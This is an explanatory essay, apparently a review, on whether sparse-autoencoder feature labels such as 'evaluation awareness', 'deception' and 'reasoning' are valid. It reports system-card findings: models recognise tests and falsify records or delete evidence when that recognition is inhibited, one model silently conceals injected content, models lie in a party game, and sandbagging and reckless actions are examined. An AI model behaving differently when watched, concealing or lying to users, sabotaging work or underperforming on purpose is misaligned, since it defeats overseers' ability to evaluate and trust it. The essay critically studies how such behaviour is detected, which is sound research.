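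| Evaluation | Mentions of tests, no steering | Harmful actions, no steering | Harmful actions with inhibition | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Steering ten random SAE features equally hard caused a smaller drop in mentions of tests and produced no harmful actions on the honeypots, so general damage is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But ten is a small sample. If a quarter of all random features could cause harmful actions, a sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time. A closer comparison would have been to inhibit the features for document formatting and for colons in structured data, which had become more active on the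 same honeypots. If that had caused harmful actions too, the effect would have had little to do with recognising tests.

Anthropic acknowledges that its directions might mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, but considers this unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the passages that activate the features seem to be about ethics. However, the "fake or suspicious content" feature promotes the word "fraud", and the honeypots include chances to falsify records and delete evidence. Inhibiting this feature could therefore make the model worse at recognising fraud, rather than worse at recognising tests. One transcript is evidence against this explanation, because the model, with the feature inhibited, still recognised the wrongdoing. It used data marked "Do Not Use" while writing that this violated the policy.

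The features were much less informative about the model's natural behaviour. In 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model, feature activations only weakly predicted harmful behaviour among the responses that didn't mention a test. Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small share of the variation.

The card gives no false positive or false negative rates for the labels, such as the sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured. Researchers could estimate these rates by writing two versions of each scenario, one realistic and one obviously artificial. A feature for recognising tests should be more active on the artificial version, whether or not the scenario involves fraud.

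If the features represent something else, some of the resulting work may be unnecessary. Anthropic used the findings to argue for more realistic tests, which would be useful anyway. For its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic also removed training material that it suspected of increasing evaluation awareness.

An error would matter more for the reassuring part of the result. Anthropic points out that even with inhibition, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least about as well as its predecessors, and Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* told general readers that the results don't suggest hidden misalignment. But the 14 directions may cover only part of what lets the model recognise a test. If so, the inhibited model would still partly recognise the honeypots, and it could misbehave more often in real use than the measured 8–9%.

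The follow-up on Opus 4.5 has the same weakness. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports that inhibition increased misbehaviour only slightly, and infers that evaluation awareness affects Opus 4.5's behaviour less. In simulated conversations, random features also increased misbehaviour, though by less. On tests of flattery and of helping a developer mislead users, random directions sometimes had effects of similar size. The weaker effect could mean that tests affect the model less, or that the new directions capture its recognition of tests less well. Anthropic warns that the two sets of experiments are not directly comparable. As a positive control, researchers could tell the model in the prompt that it is in a test, measure how its behaviour changes, and check that inhibition reverses the change.

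### Concealment and deception in Claude Opus 4.5

In an automated audit, one model plays the user and the tools while another responds. During one such audit, an early version of Opus 4.5 searched the web for news about interpretability research, and the auditor returned invented reports that Anthropic had dissolved its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model being audited had been told that the user wouldn't see the search results. It ignored the reports and wrote a cheerful summary of progress in the field.

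Anthropic claims that the model internally identified the reports as a prompt injection (text planted in a tool's output to manipulate it) and regarded its silence about them as concealment or deception.

These claims come from looking at which of about 3 million SAE features were active on the transcript. The active features included ones for prompt injections, for ignoring them, for "fake explanations" and for "holding back one's true thoughts". The labels came from passages that activate each feature. Reading the labels of active features is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but there are many to choose from. Hundreds of features can be active at a single token, so a whole transcript may activate thousands, and a researcher who suspects concealment is quite likely to find one with a fitting label.

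Two further checks gave some support. Anthropic monitored the features on a random sample of training transcripts and saw the same pattern in several, including one where the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals. It also had the model continue the search transcript in the role of an outside analyst, and 12 of the 30 resulting analyses raised the possibility that the answer was uncooperative or deceptive. So the model can recognise the omission as possible deception when it reads the finished conversation, but this doesn't show that it did so while answering.

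The card doesn't report how often the "holding back" feature is active when a model has nothing to hide, or what happens when researchers steer it. Another feature in the same card, which Anthropic labelled "fraud/deception", shows why the false positive rate matters. It was often active when a user asked the model to play a human character, even in a harmless exercise for training call-centre staff.

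Anthropic takes the feature's activation on harmless roleplay as evidence that the model has learned to associate roleplay with deception, and advises caution about training models to play humans. But this activation could equally be evidence against labeling the feature "deception". The passages that most activate the feature often involve someone assuming a false identity, and it promotes the word "disguise". The label "pretending to be someone else" would fit both observations, and a feature with that label should be active during roleplay. Researchers could distinguish the two labels by testing the feature on text about a seller who hides a car's defects without assuming a false identity, and on text about an actor rehearsing a part, who deceives no one.

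So far, little depends on whether either label is correct. Anthropic already suspected that training against prompt injections had taught the model to leave things out, and the omission is visible in the transcript. If the "holding back" label is wrong, Anthropic loses its reason to think that the model represents these omissions as concealment, but still has reason to examine the training.

### Features labelled "deception" in Llama 3.3 70B

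Independent researchers have tested deception features in openly available models. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) claims that such features mostly fail to detect or control lying. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) claims that deception features control whether a model says it is conscious, possibly because they control its honesty. Both groups steered Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with SAE features from the company Goodfire, selected by label.

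DeLeeuw and colleagues adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the opposing team. They gave each model an invented record of the first rounds and told it that it was the secret leader. The model then had to answer when the other players asked which side it was on. Lying gave it a better chance of winning than telling the truth. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

They then examined features of a Gemma model. Those labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. In Llama, they turned more than 100 deception-related features down and up, but the model kept lying. By contrast, turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them, as expected.

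The banana result shows that the steering tool worked, but it may not carry over to lying, which is a behavior of the model rather than a topic. A feature labeled "falsehoods in political speech" may activate on articles about dishonest politicians and stay inactive when the model itself lies. The label would then correctly describe the text that activates the feature, but the feature would be useless for detecting the model's own lies.

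DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They ran between 2 and 30 games per model and didn't report how often each feature was active. They also give no results for games in which the model tells the truth. Even the "secrecy" feature may not detect lying, because the whole game is about secrets and the feature could be just as active when the model is truthful.

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts about insider trading, and features separated the prompts where it made the illegal trade from those where it refused. They suggest that the features reflect ethical decisions. But features from the smaller Llama 8B also separated the two groups. The description suggests that the 8B model was only reading text from an experiment on the 70B model. If so, its features must have responded to something in the text, not to the decision. Their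 labels, such as "securities market regulation" and "quantity fields in structured data", also suggest that they responded to the text.

Berg and colleagues asked Llama to keep its attention on its own focus, then asked whether it was conscious and told it to answer honestly. In each trial, they steered two to four features for deception or roleplay. The model answered yes in 96% of 50 trials when they suppressed the features and in 16% when they amplified them. They write that this result, taken at face value, implies that the model may be playing a role when it denies having experiences, but they don't claim that it is conscious.

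They supported this interpretation with tests on other questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the model's average score was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. Steering had little effect on how readily the model produced violent, sexual or other restricted content, so it probably didn't just weaken the model's safety training. When they replaced the prompt about focus with three other prompts, the model never claimed to have experiences, whether they suppressed or amplified the features.

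The main text reports no results for steering unrelated features at the same strength and no TruthfulQA score for the unsteered model. If the unsteered model also scored about 0.44, suppression did not make it more truthful, and amplification made its answers worse, which many strong edits would also do.

The amplified features might also have increased denials without making the model dishonest. One is labeled "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature". Amplifying it could raise the subject of an AI hiding what it is, and the model might respond with its standard statement that it is an AI without experiences. Asking the model whether it has a body would help distinguish these explanations, because the model should sometimes say yes if amplification makes it lie, but say no even more firmly if amplification triggers the standard statement.

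The two studies are hard to reconcile if the labels are right. Both steered a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", apparently the same one. If it controlled honesty in general, turning it down should have reduced lying in the game. The conflict isn't conclusive, because DeLeeuw and colleagues used a strength of 1, while Berg and colleagues stayed within 0.6, the range in which Goodfire's features are reportedly most stable. Running both tasks with the same features and strengths, and with random features for comparison, would settle much of this.

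Comparison with random directions can support a deception label as well as undermine it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compared directions for deception with six random ones. Without steering, a judge gave the model's answers an average score of 49.7 for deceiving by omission. Subtracting a direction taken from prompts that tell the model to deceive lowered this to 14.2 at the highest strength, while the random directions gave scores between 40.2 and 63.8. The score for fabrication was 6.2 without steering. Small edits along the deception directions lowered it to between 1.0 and 2.3, but at the highest strength one of these directions raised it to 35.8, so a study that used only that strength could have reached the opposite conclusion.

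The random control in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) is much less informative. The paper's features come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a component's output from its input. A feature counted as a deception feature if steering it changed whether the model revealed a secret key, and 112 features qualified. The controls were groups of ten drawn from the same 112, so they can't show how many ordinary features would have qualified. The rule also treated every answer that didn't reveal the key as deceptive, so a feature that merely garbled the answer could qualify.

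If the labels in Berg and colleagues' experiment are wrong, the 96% and 16% figures still measure how steering changes the model's answers, but they no longer indicate which answers are honest. Readers who trusted the labels might credit a model with experiences it doesn't have. Berg and colleagues warn that the opposite mistake, ignoring real experiences, could be worse.

### Leads and evidence of safety

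An inaccurate label can still be useful for finding transcripts worth reviewing. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 answers conceal something, and that a "concealment" feature is active on 60% of these and on 1% of the rest. By reading only the 112 or so answers on which the feature is active, reviewers would find 12 of the 20. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 similarly describes SAE features as practical tools for investigating behaviour.

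The same feature is much less useful for showing that an answer conceals nothing. The last column of the table gives the probability that a suspicious answer conceals something when the feature is inactive, if that probability was 20% before anyone looked at the feature.

| Share of concealing answers that activate the feature | Answers to read | Concealing answers found (of 20) | Probability of concealment if the feature is inactive |
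|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 101 | 1 | 19.3% |
| 60% | 112 | 12 | 9.2% |
| 95% | 119 | 19 | 1.2% |

Checking more answers helps only if the feature misses concealment at random. If a model concealed something in ten tests and the feature had an independent 60% chance of being active in each, the feature would be inactive in all ten about once in 10,000 times. But a feature that responds to talk about deception will miss every lie told without such talk, as the features in the party game may have done, so a thousand tests with lies of that kind would provide hardly more reassurance than one.

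Developers also use interpretability to make claims about what a model knew when it misbehaved. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. False positives matter most for a claim like this. If such an analysis relied on a feature that was active whenever a text mentioned rules, the analysis would indicate that the model was aware of breaking rules even when it was not.

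Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 places its analyses of the model's internals in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is. False negatives matter more there, because a missed problem could make the assessment look more reliable than it is. The card also bases its judgement of very low alignment risk on behavioural tests, monitoring and comparison with earlier models, so one mislabelled feature wouldn't overturn it.

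Several kinds of evidence provide less support if they share a weakness. The forum post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes this criticism of another Anthropic card. Most of that card's evaluators come from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Automatic feature labels could have the same problem if a related model writes them.

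If steering a model by inhibiting a direction makes it delete evidence, the developer learns that a fairly small internal change can produce this behaviour, whatever the direction represents. But if the model's behaviour doesn't change, that is reassuring only if the direction represents what its label says. For example, Anthropic inhibited directions for evaluation awareness and refusal in Opus 4.5 to see whether the model was deliberately underperforming on biology questions, and its scores didn't change significantly. A positive control would be to tell the model to underperform and check that the same edits restore its scores. According to the forum post *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging*, earlier researchers added noise to the weights or activations of a model told to underperform, and this restored its abilities.

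## Published proposals for a standard of evidence

Ma and colleagues' three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature are one possible standard. Other researchers have proposed checklists, scores and statistical guarantees for interpretability claims in general. Applying each proposal to the same claim, "this feature represents reasoning", shows how much they differ.

### Why a broader claim needs more evidence

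Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with tests. An intelligence test produces a count of correct answers, but an employer wants to know about ability. According to the argument-based theory of validity, a test is not valid or invalid in itself, and only a particular inference from its scores can be. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this theory to machine-learning benchmarks. In their notation, a measurement M supports an inference I only together with further assumptions A:

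M and A → I

Researchers first state the inference and list the conditions that would make it valid. They then collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. For example, when researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, by the original procedure, models scored about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet gives a doubtful estimate of a model's error rate on images in general, but fairly good evidence of which models are better.

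The same steps can be adapted to features:

| Claim about a candidate feature | What else has to be true | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| It is more active on s1K traces than on Pile texts | The samples are representative and large enough | Strong |
| It is more active on reasoning from other sources | The difference survives a change of subject, style and author | Weak, since two datasets gave largely different lists of features |
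| It detects reasoning | The texts differ in reasoning and not just in wording | Mostly negative, from injected cues and counterexamples |
| The model uses it to represent reasoning | Changing it alters the model's reasoning as the label predicts | Inconclusive |
| A safety monitor should rely on it | Its error rates are acceptable in actual use | Not measured in these studies |

Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions for generalising to new data of the same kind, two more for extending the result to other benchmarks, and another three for extending it to the underlying concept. If, for illustration, each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold would be 73% for the first three, 59% for five and 43% for all eight. Real conditions are not independent, but adding one can never make it more likely that all of them hold. The conditions are sufficient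 but not strictly necessary, so a claim that fails one is unsupported but may still be true.

More evidence helps only if it concerns the weak step. Another 10,000 s1K traces would add support for the first row of the table, which is already well supported, but not for the third.

### What the word "represents" implies

Joshi and colleagues tie the required evidence to the wording of the claim. The codebook for their pilot study places "represents" at the counterfactual level, their highest, because the word suggests that the model's computation depends on the feature. Contrastive selection provides evidence of association only, so a claim based on it that "this feature represents reasoning" is two levels above the evidence. With evidence from steering, the claim would be one level above.

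Joshi and colleagues treat steering as partial evidence and would also want to see that the direction works on other kinds of text, that its effects are specific, and ideally that it combines predictably with other interventions. They concede that counterfactual evidence is exceptionally difficult to obtain, so under a strict reading of their standard, hardly anyone could currently write that a direction "represents" a concept.

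They also explain why a good reconstruction doesn't establish what a feature means. Suppose that an autoencoder without a sparsity penalty has one coordinate for speech and another for music. If someone replaced them with two blends of speech and music and changed the decoder to undo the blending, the reconstruction would be identical, so the training objective doesn't favor the unblended version. A sparsity penalty rules out many blends but doesn't guarantee a unique solution. One remedy is training data in which the concepts vary separately. If every passage with reasoning also contained "wait", and no other passage did, no one could tell from the data which of the two a feature tracks.

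Joshi and colleagues end with a checklist of seven items. For a typical candidate from the study by Ma and colleagues, the answers might be:

1. **Quantity measured:** the difference in peak activation between s1K traces and Pile texts, both cut to 64 tokens.
2. **Level of the method:** association.
3. **Level the claim requires:** counterfactual, for "represents".
4. **Does the method reach that level?** No, so the researcher must add experiments or write "is more active on".
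5. **Alternatives not ruled out:** mathematical notation, first-person style, the layout of a worked solution.
6. **Robustness tests:** a second reasoning dataset.
7. **Scope:** one layer of one model.

The fifth answer is probably the most useful, because it lists the rival labels that a short name like "reasoning feature" hides.

The checklist conflicts with the codebook on one point. It gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association, whereas the codebook places "encodes" at the top level, next to "represents". The same sentence could therefore pass the checklist and count as a two-level gap in the pilot study. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting the measured quantity instead of using either verb.

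### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes scores for the effect of a feature, or of any other component, on a behaviour. Let M be a measure of the behaviour, such as the share of mathematics problems that the model solves:

necessity = 1 − (M with the feature removed) / (M normally)

sufficiency = (M with everything except the feature replaced by reference values) / (M normally)

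specificity = (effect on the target behaviour) / (sum of the effects on the target and on control behaviours)

Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems normally and 54% without the feature, and that removing the feature also lowers factual recall and translation scores by one percentage point each. The feature's necessity is 1 − 54/60, or 0.10, and its specificity is 6/8, or 0.75. Its sufficiency would be close to zero even if it represented reasoning perfectly, because a model also needs features for the numbers, the question and the words of the answer. Sufficiency is therefore a reasonable requirement for a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a task, but not for a single feature.

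Specificity depends heavily on the choice of control behaviours. With six more controls that each lost one point, the same feature would score 6/14, or 0.43. The score also ignores the size of the effects, so a feature whose effects were all a hundred times smaller would still score 0.75. The survey recommends using random components of matched size as a baseline for the necessity and sufficiency scores.

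A feature can score well on both necessity and specificity and still have the wrong label. For example, removing a feature that detects the word "wait" might sharply reduce backtracking without affecting factual recall or translation, so the feature could be mislabelled as representing backtracking. To detect the error, researchers would need a control behaviour that involves the word without the reasoning, such as writing dialogue in which a character tells someone to wait. The survey calls for relevant controls, but a researcher who hasn't considered that the feature might detect the word won't include this one.

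The survey also proposes a score for paraphrases:

consistency = 1 − (variance of the effect across paraphrases) / (mean squared effect)

If removing a feature lowers a model's score by 2 points on each of three paraphrases, consistency is 1. If the losses are 4, 2 and 0 points, the variance is 2.67 and the mean square 6.67, so consistency is 0.6. Consistency concerns the effect of removing the feature, while the semantic invariance that Ma and colleagues require concerns the feature's activation. A feature could be equally active on every paraphrase but affect the model's answer on only some of them.

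These scores cover one of five dimensions in a larger framework. The other four require that a method's importance scores match the measured effects, that the components account for most of the behaviour, that findings survive changes such as a new random seed, and that people can use the explanations. The survey recommends reporting all five, including poor results, but notes that this could require too many resources for large studies and that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis. The framework therefore specifies what to report about a reasoning feature, but not which scores would justify the name.

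### Claims that make risky predictions

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a more general standard in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They argue that interpretability can help evaluate models only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
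|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models (which base their output on concepts defined by experts) | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps (which show how strongly a model weights each word) | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These entries are judgements about whole families, so they can't decide an individual case. For example, the claim that an SAE feature represents Arabic script is easier to test than the claim that one represents "abstract thought", although both features come from the same method.

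The claim that a feature represents reasoning becomes falsifiable once researchers say what would count against it. Ma and colleagues did this, and their candidate features failed. Being falsifiable is not by itself evidence that a claim is true.

To explain reproducibility, Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data mentions only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word might respond to doctors or to men, and no one can tell which from the training data. The model may be biased if the neuron responds to doctors, but its choice could be legitimate if the neuron responds to men. Repeating the experiment on similar data may never rule out either interpretation. Lee and colleagues conclude that the only way to decide between the two is to test them on new cases where their predictions differ, such as a man who isn't a doctor.

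Reasoning and first-person planning occur together in much the same way in the General Inquiry traces, but a terse proof or a list of chores would contain one without the other.

A more demanding prediction would be about something that wasn't used to choose the label. For example, if a feature represents checking one's work, solutions where it is inactive should contain more uncorrected mistakes than solutions where it is active, when the solutions are equally long and the problems equally hard. A feature that only detects the word "wait" might also pass this test, since the word often accompanies a correction, so researchers would have to compare solutions with the same number of cue words.

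Fazl Barez co-wrote both this paper and the survey, so their agreement that higher standards are needed is not fully independent.

### Scores that hardly depend on the label

A score can support a label only if a wrong label would score lower. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) test whether metrics meet this condition. They remove labels from a dataset or add extra ones, and check whether a metric's score changes.

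An invented example shows why some metrics would fail. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts contain a concept and a feature is active on exactly those 100. The table gives the feature's scores when the labels are correct, when half of them are removed, and when the label is instead added to 100 texts without the concept. Precision is the share of activating texts that have the label.

| Metric | Correct labels | Half removed | 100 wrong labels added |
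|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Specificity (inactive when the label is absent) | 100% | 94.7% | 100% |
| ROC-AUC | 1 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Removing labels imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "algebraic reasoning" for a feature that responds to all reasoning. Sensitivity doesn't change. ROC-AUC barely changes, because the 50 texts that lost their label are a small part of the unlabelled group. Adding labels imitates a description that is too broad, and precision doesn't fall. Only correlation falls substantially in both cases, so a researcher who reported just one of the other metrics could give a poor description a good score.

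Even correlation can't separate two labels that mark exactly the same texts, as "reasoning" and "contains 'wait'" would if the two always occurred together.

The certificate that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose doesn't depend on labels at all. It concerns whether an SAE's reconstruction preserves enough of the model's predictive behaviour. They replace the activations in one layer with the reconstruction, let the remaining layers run as usual, and measure how well this altered model predicts the next token. From this they calculate an upper limit on the original model's average loss, in bits per token, where lower is better:

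limit = loss of the altered model + average change in loss + (16.97 × share of inputs needing an unlisted feature) + sampling margin

The list consists of the features that were active on a separate calibration set. For Llama-3-8B, the largest possible difference between two losses is 16.97. This is also practically the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, so a limit below it counts as informative. For layer 30 with 10,000 test samples, the four terms are about 6.21, 0.92, 0.05 and 0.75, which gives a limit of 7.9 bits. For layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the limit would stay above 16.97 with any number of samples.

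The criterion is lenient, since the SAE for layer 20 also met it even though the altered model's top prediction matched the original's only 36% of the time. The early layers may have done badly partly because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only a fixed number of the strongest features in every SAE, whether or not it was trained that way.

Swapping the labels of two features would not change any term in the formula. The method therefore certifies the reconstruction but not the labels, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that the meaning of individual features is outside its scope.

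A failed certificate can still matter for the dispute over reasoning. If a dictionary loses much of what the model uses to make predictions, not finding a reasoning feature in it is weak evidence that the model lacks one. Researchers should measure this loss on reasoning traces, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal averaged it over English web text, which could hide a failure specific to reasoning.

### How many errors a label can survive

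None of these proposals settles how strict the standard should be. Ma and colleagues favour a strict one, under which a feature with systematic counterexamples is mislabelled. The best argument for this is that a label should predict when the feature will be active. Given the description "first-person template with sequence words" for feature 1123, Gemini wrote texts about server racks and coffee that activated the feature. The label "reasoning" predicted that they would not. The template is therefore the better label, even if the feature is also active on most reasoning traces. This argument depends on the counterexamples being systematic, because scattered errors that no rival description explains would only show that the feature is noisy.

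One objection to a yes-or-no test is that reasoning is a matter of degree, so a passage containing a little of it is a borderline case that the test counts as a failure. The ImageNet result suggests a narrower claim that might still hold, namely that the feature ranks passages correctly by how much reasoning they contain, even if no threshold separates reasoning from its absence. To test this, researchers could compare the feature's activation with readers' ratings. They would need to compare passages with the same cue words, because a "wait" detector would also rank passages fairly well if longer chains of reasoning contained more "wait"s.

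Another objection is that cues are part of how people and models express reasoning. "Therefore" marks an inference, and a paraphrase without such words may make the inference harder to recognise. Ma and colleagues partly agree, describing cues and reasoning as often coupled rather than opposed. But if the two always occurred together, the activations would support the label "the usual wording of reasoning" as well as they support "reasoning".

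The most serious objection is that reasoning may be spread over many features. Suppose five features each respond to a different kind of reasoning step. Each is active on its own 20% of reasoning texts and, independently, on 1% of other texts. Together they cover all the reasoning texts and only 4.9% of the others. But if each feature is either on or off, its Cohen's d is only about 0.65, below the average for the top 100 features in each of the 14 main configurations. All five could therefore have fallen outside the top 100 that Ma and colleagues tested. They might have done well in the later search for counterexamples, which paraphrases texts that activate the feature, but that search included only features from the top 100.

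Joshi and colleagues describe a related possibility, that a concept occupies a space of several dimensions and each dataset reveals a different direction within it. This could explain why s1K and General Inquiry CoT produced such different lists of features. Different cues in the two datasets would explain it too, so the mismatch doesn't favour either explanation.

Ma and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusions to individual features picked out by contrastive selection in the settings they studied. Those conclusions don't rule out features that mix cues with aspects of reasoning, reasoning spread over many features, or a nonlinear representation. In an extreme nonlinear case, two features might be both active or both inactive when the model reads reasoning, and exactly one of them active when it reads other text. Each feature could then be active on half the reasoning texts and half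 the other texts and have a Cohen's d of zero, even though the pair would identify reasoning perfectly. Ma and colleagues recommend treating a contrastive difference as a hypothesis to test.

Some researchers would avoid the dispute by judging interpretability by its results. Joshi and colleagues attribute this pragmatic view to Nanda and others, who propose choosing measurable tasks on which success would advance the ultimate goal. A feature that helps a monitor catch more errors would then be useful regardless of its label. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would hold on that task but fail in actual use. For example, a "wait" detector could help a monitor until the model learned to correct itself using different words.

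Reasoning may be distributed across many features, which limits what failures of single features can show, but this possibility doesn't support the claim that a particular group of features represents reasoning. If every failed feature could be excused as one part of a larger group, no result would count against the group. To support the claim, researchers would have to fix the group's members and the rule for combining them on one dataset, then test the whole group on another, using passages that vary reasoning and wording separately. They would also have to compare it with groups of the same size chosen by the same search to detect cue words, because five detectors for "wait", "hmm", "but", "let me" and "I need to" could cover most reasoning traces without responding to reasoning.
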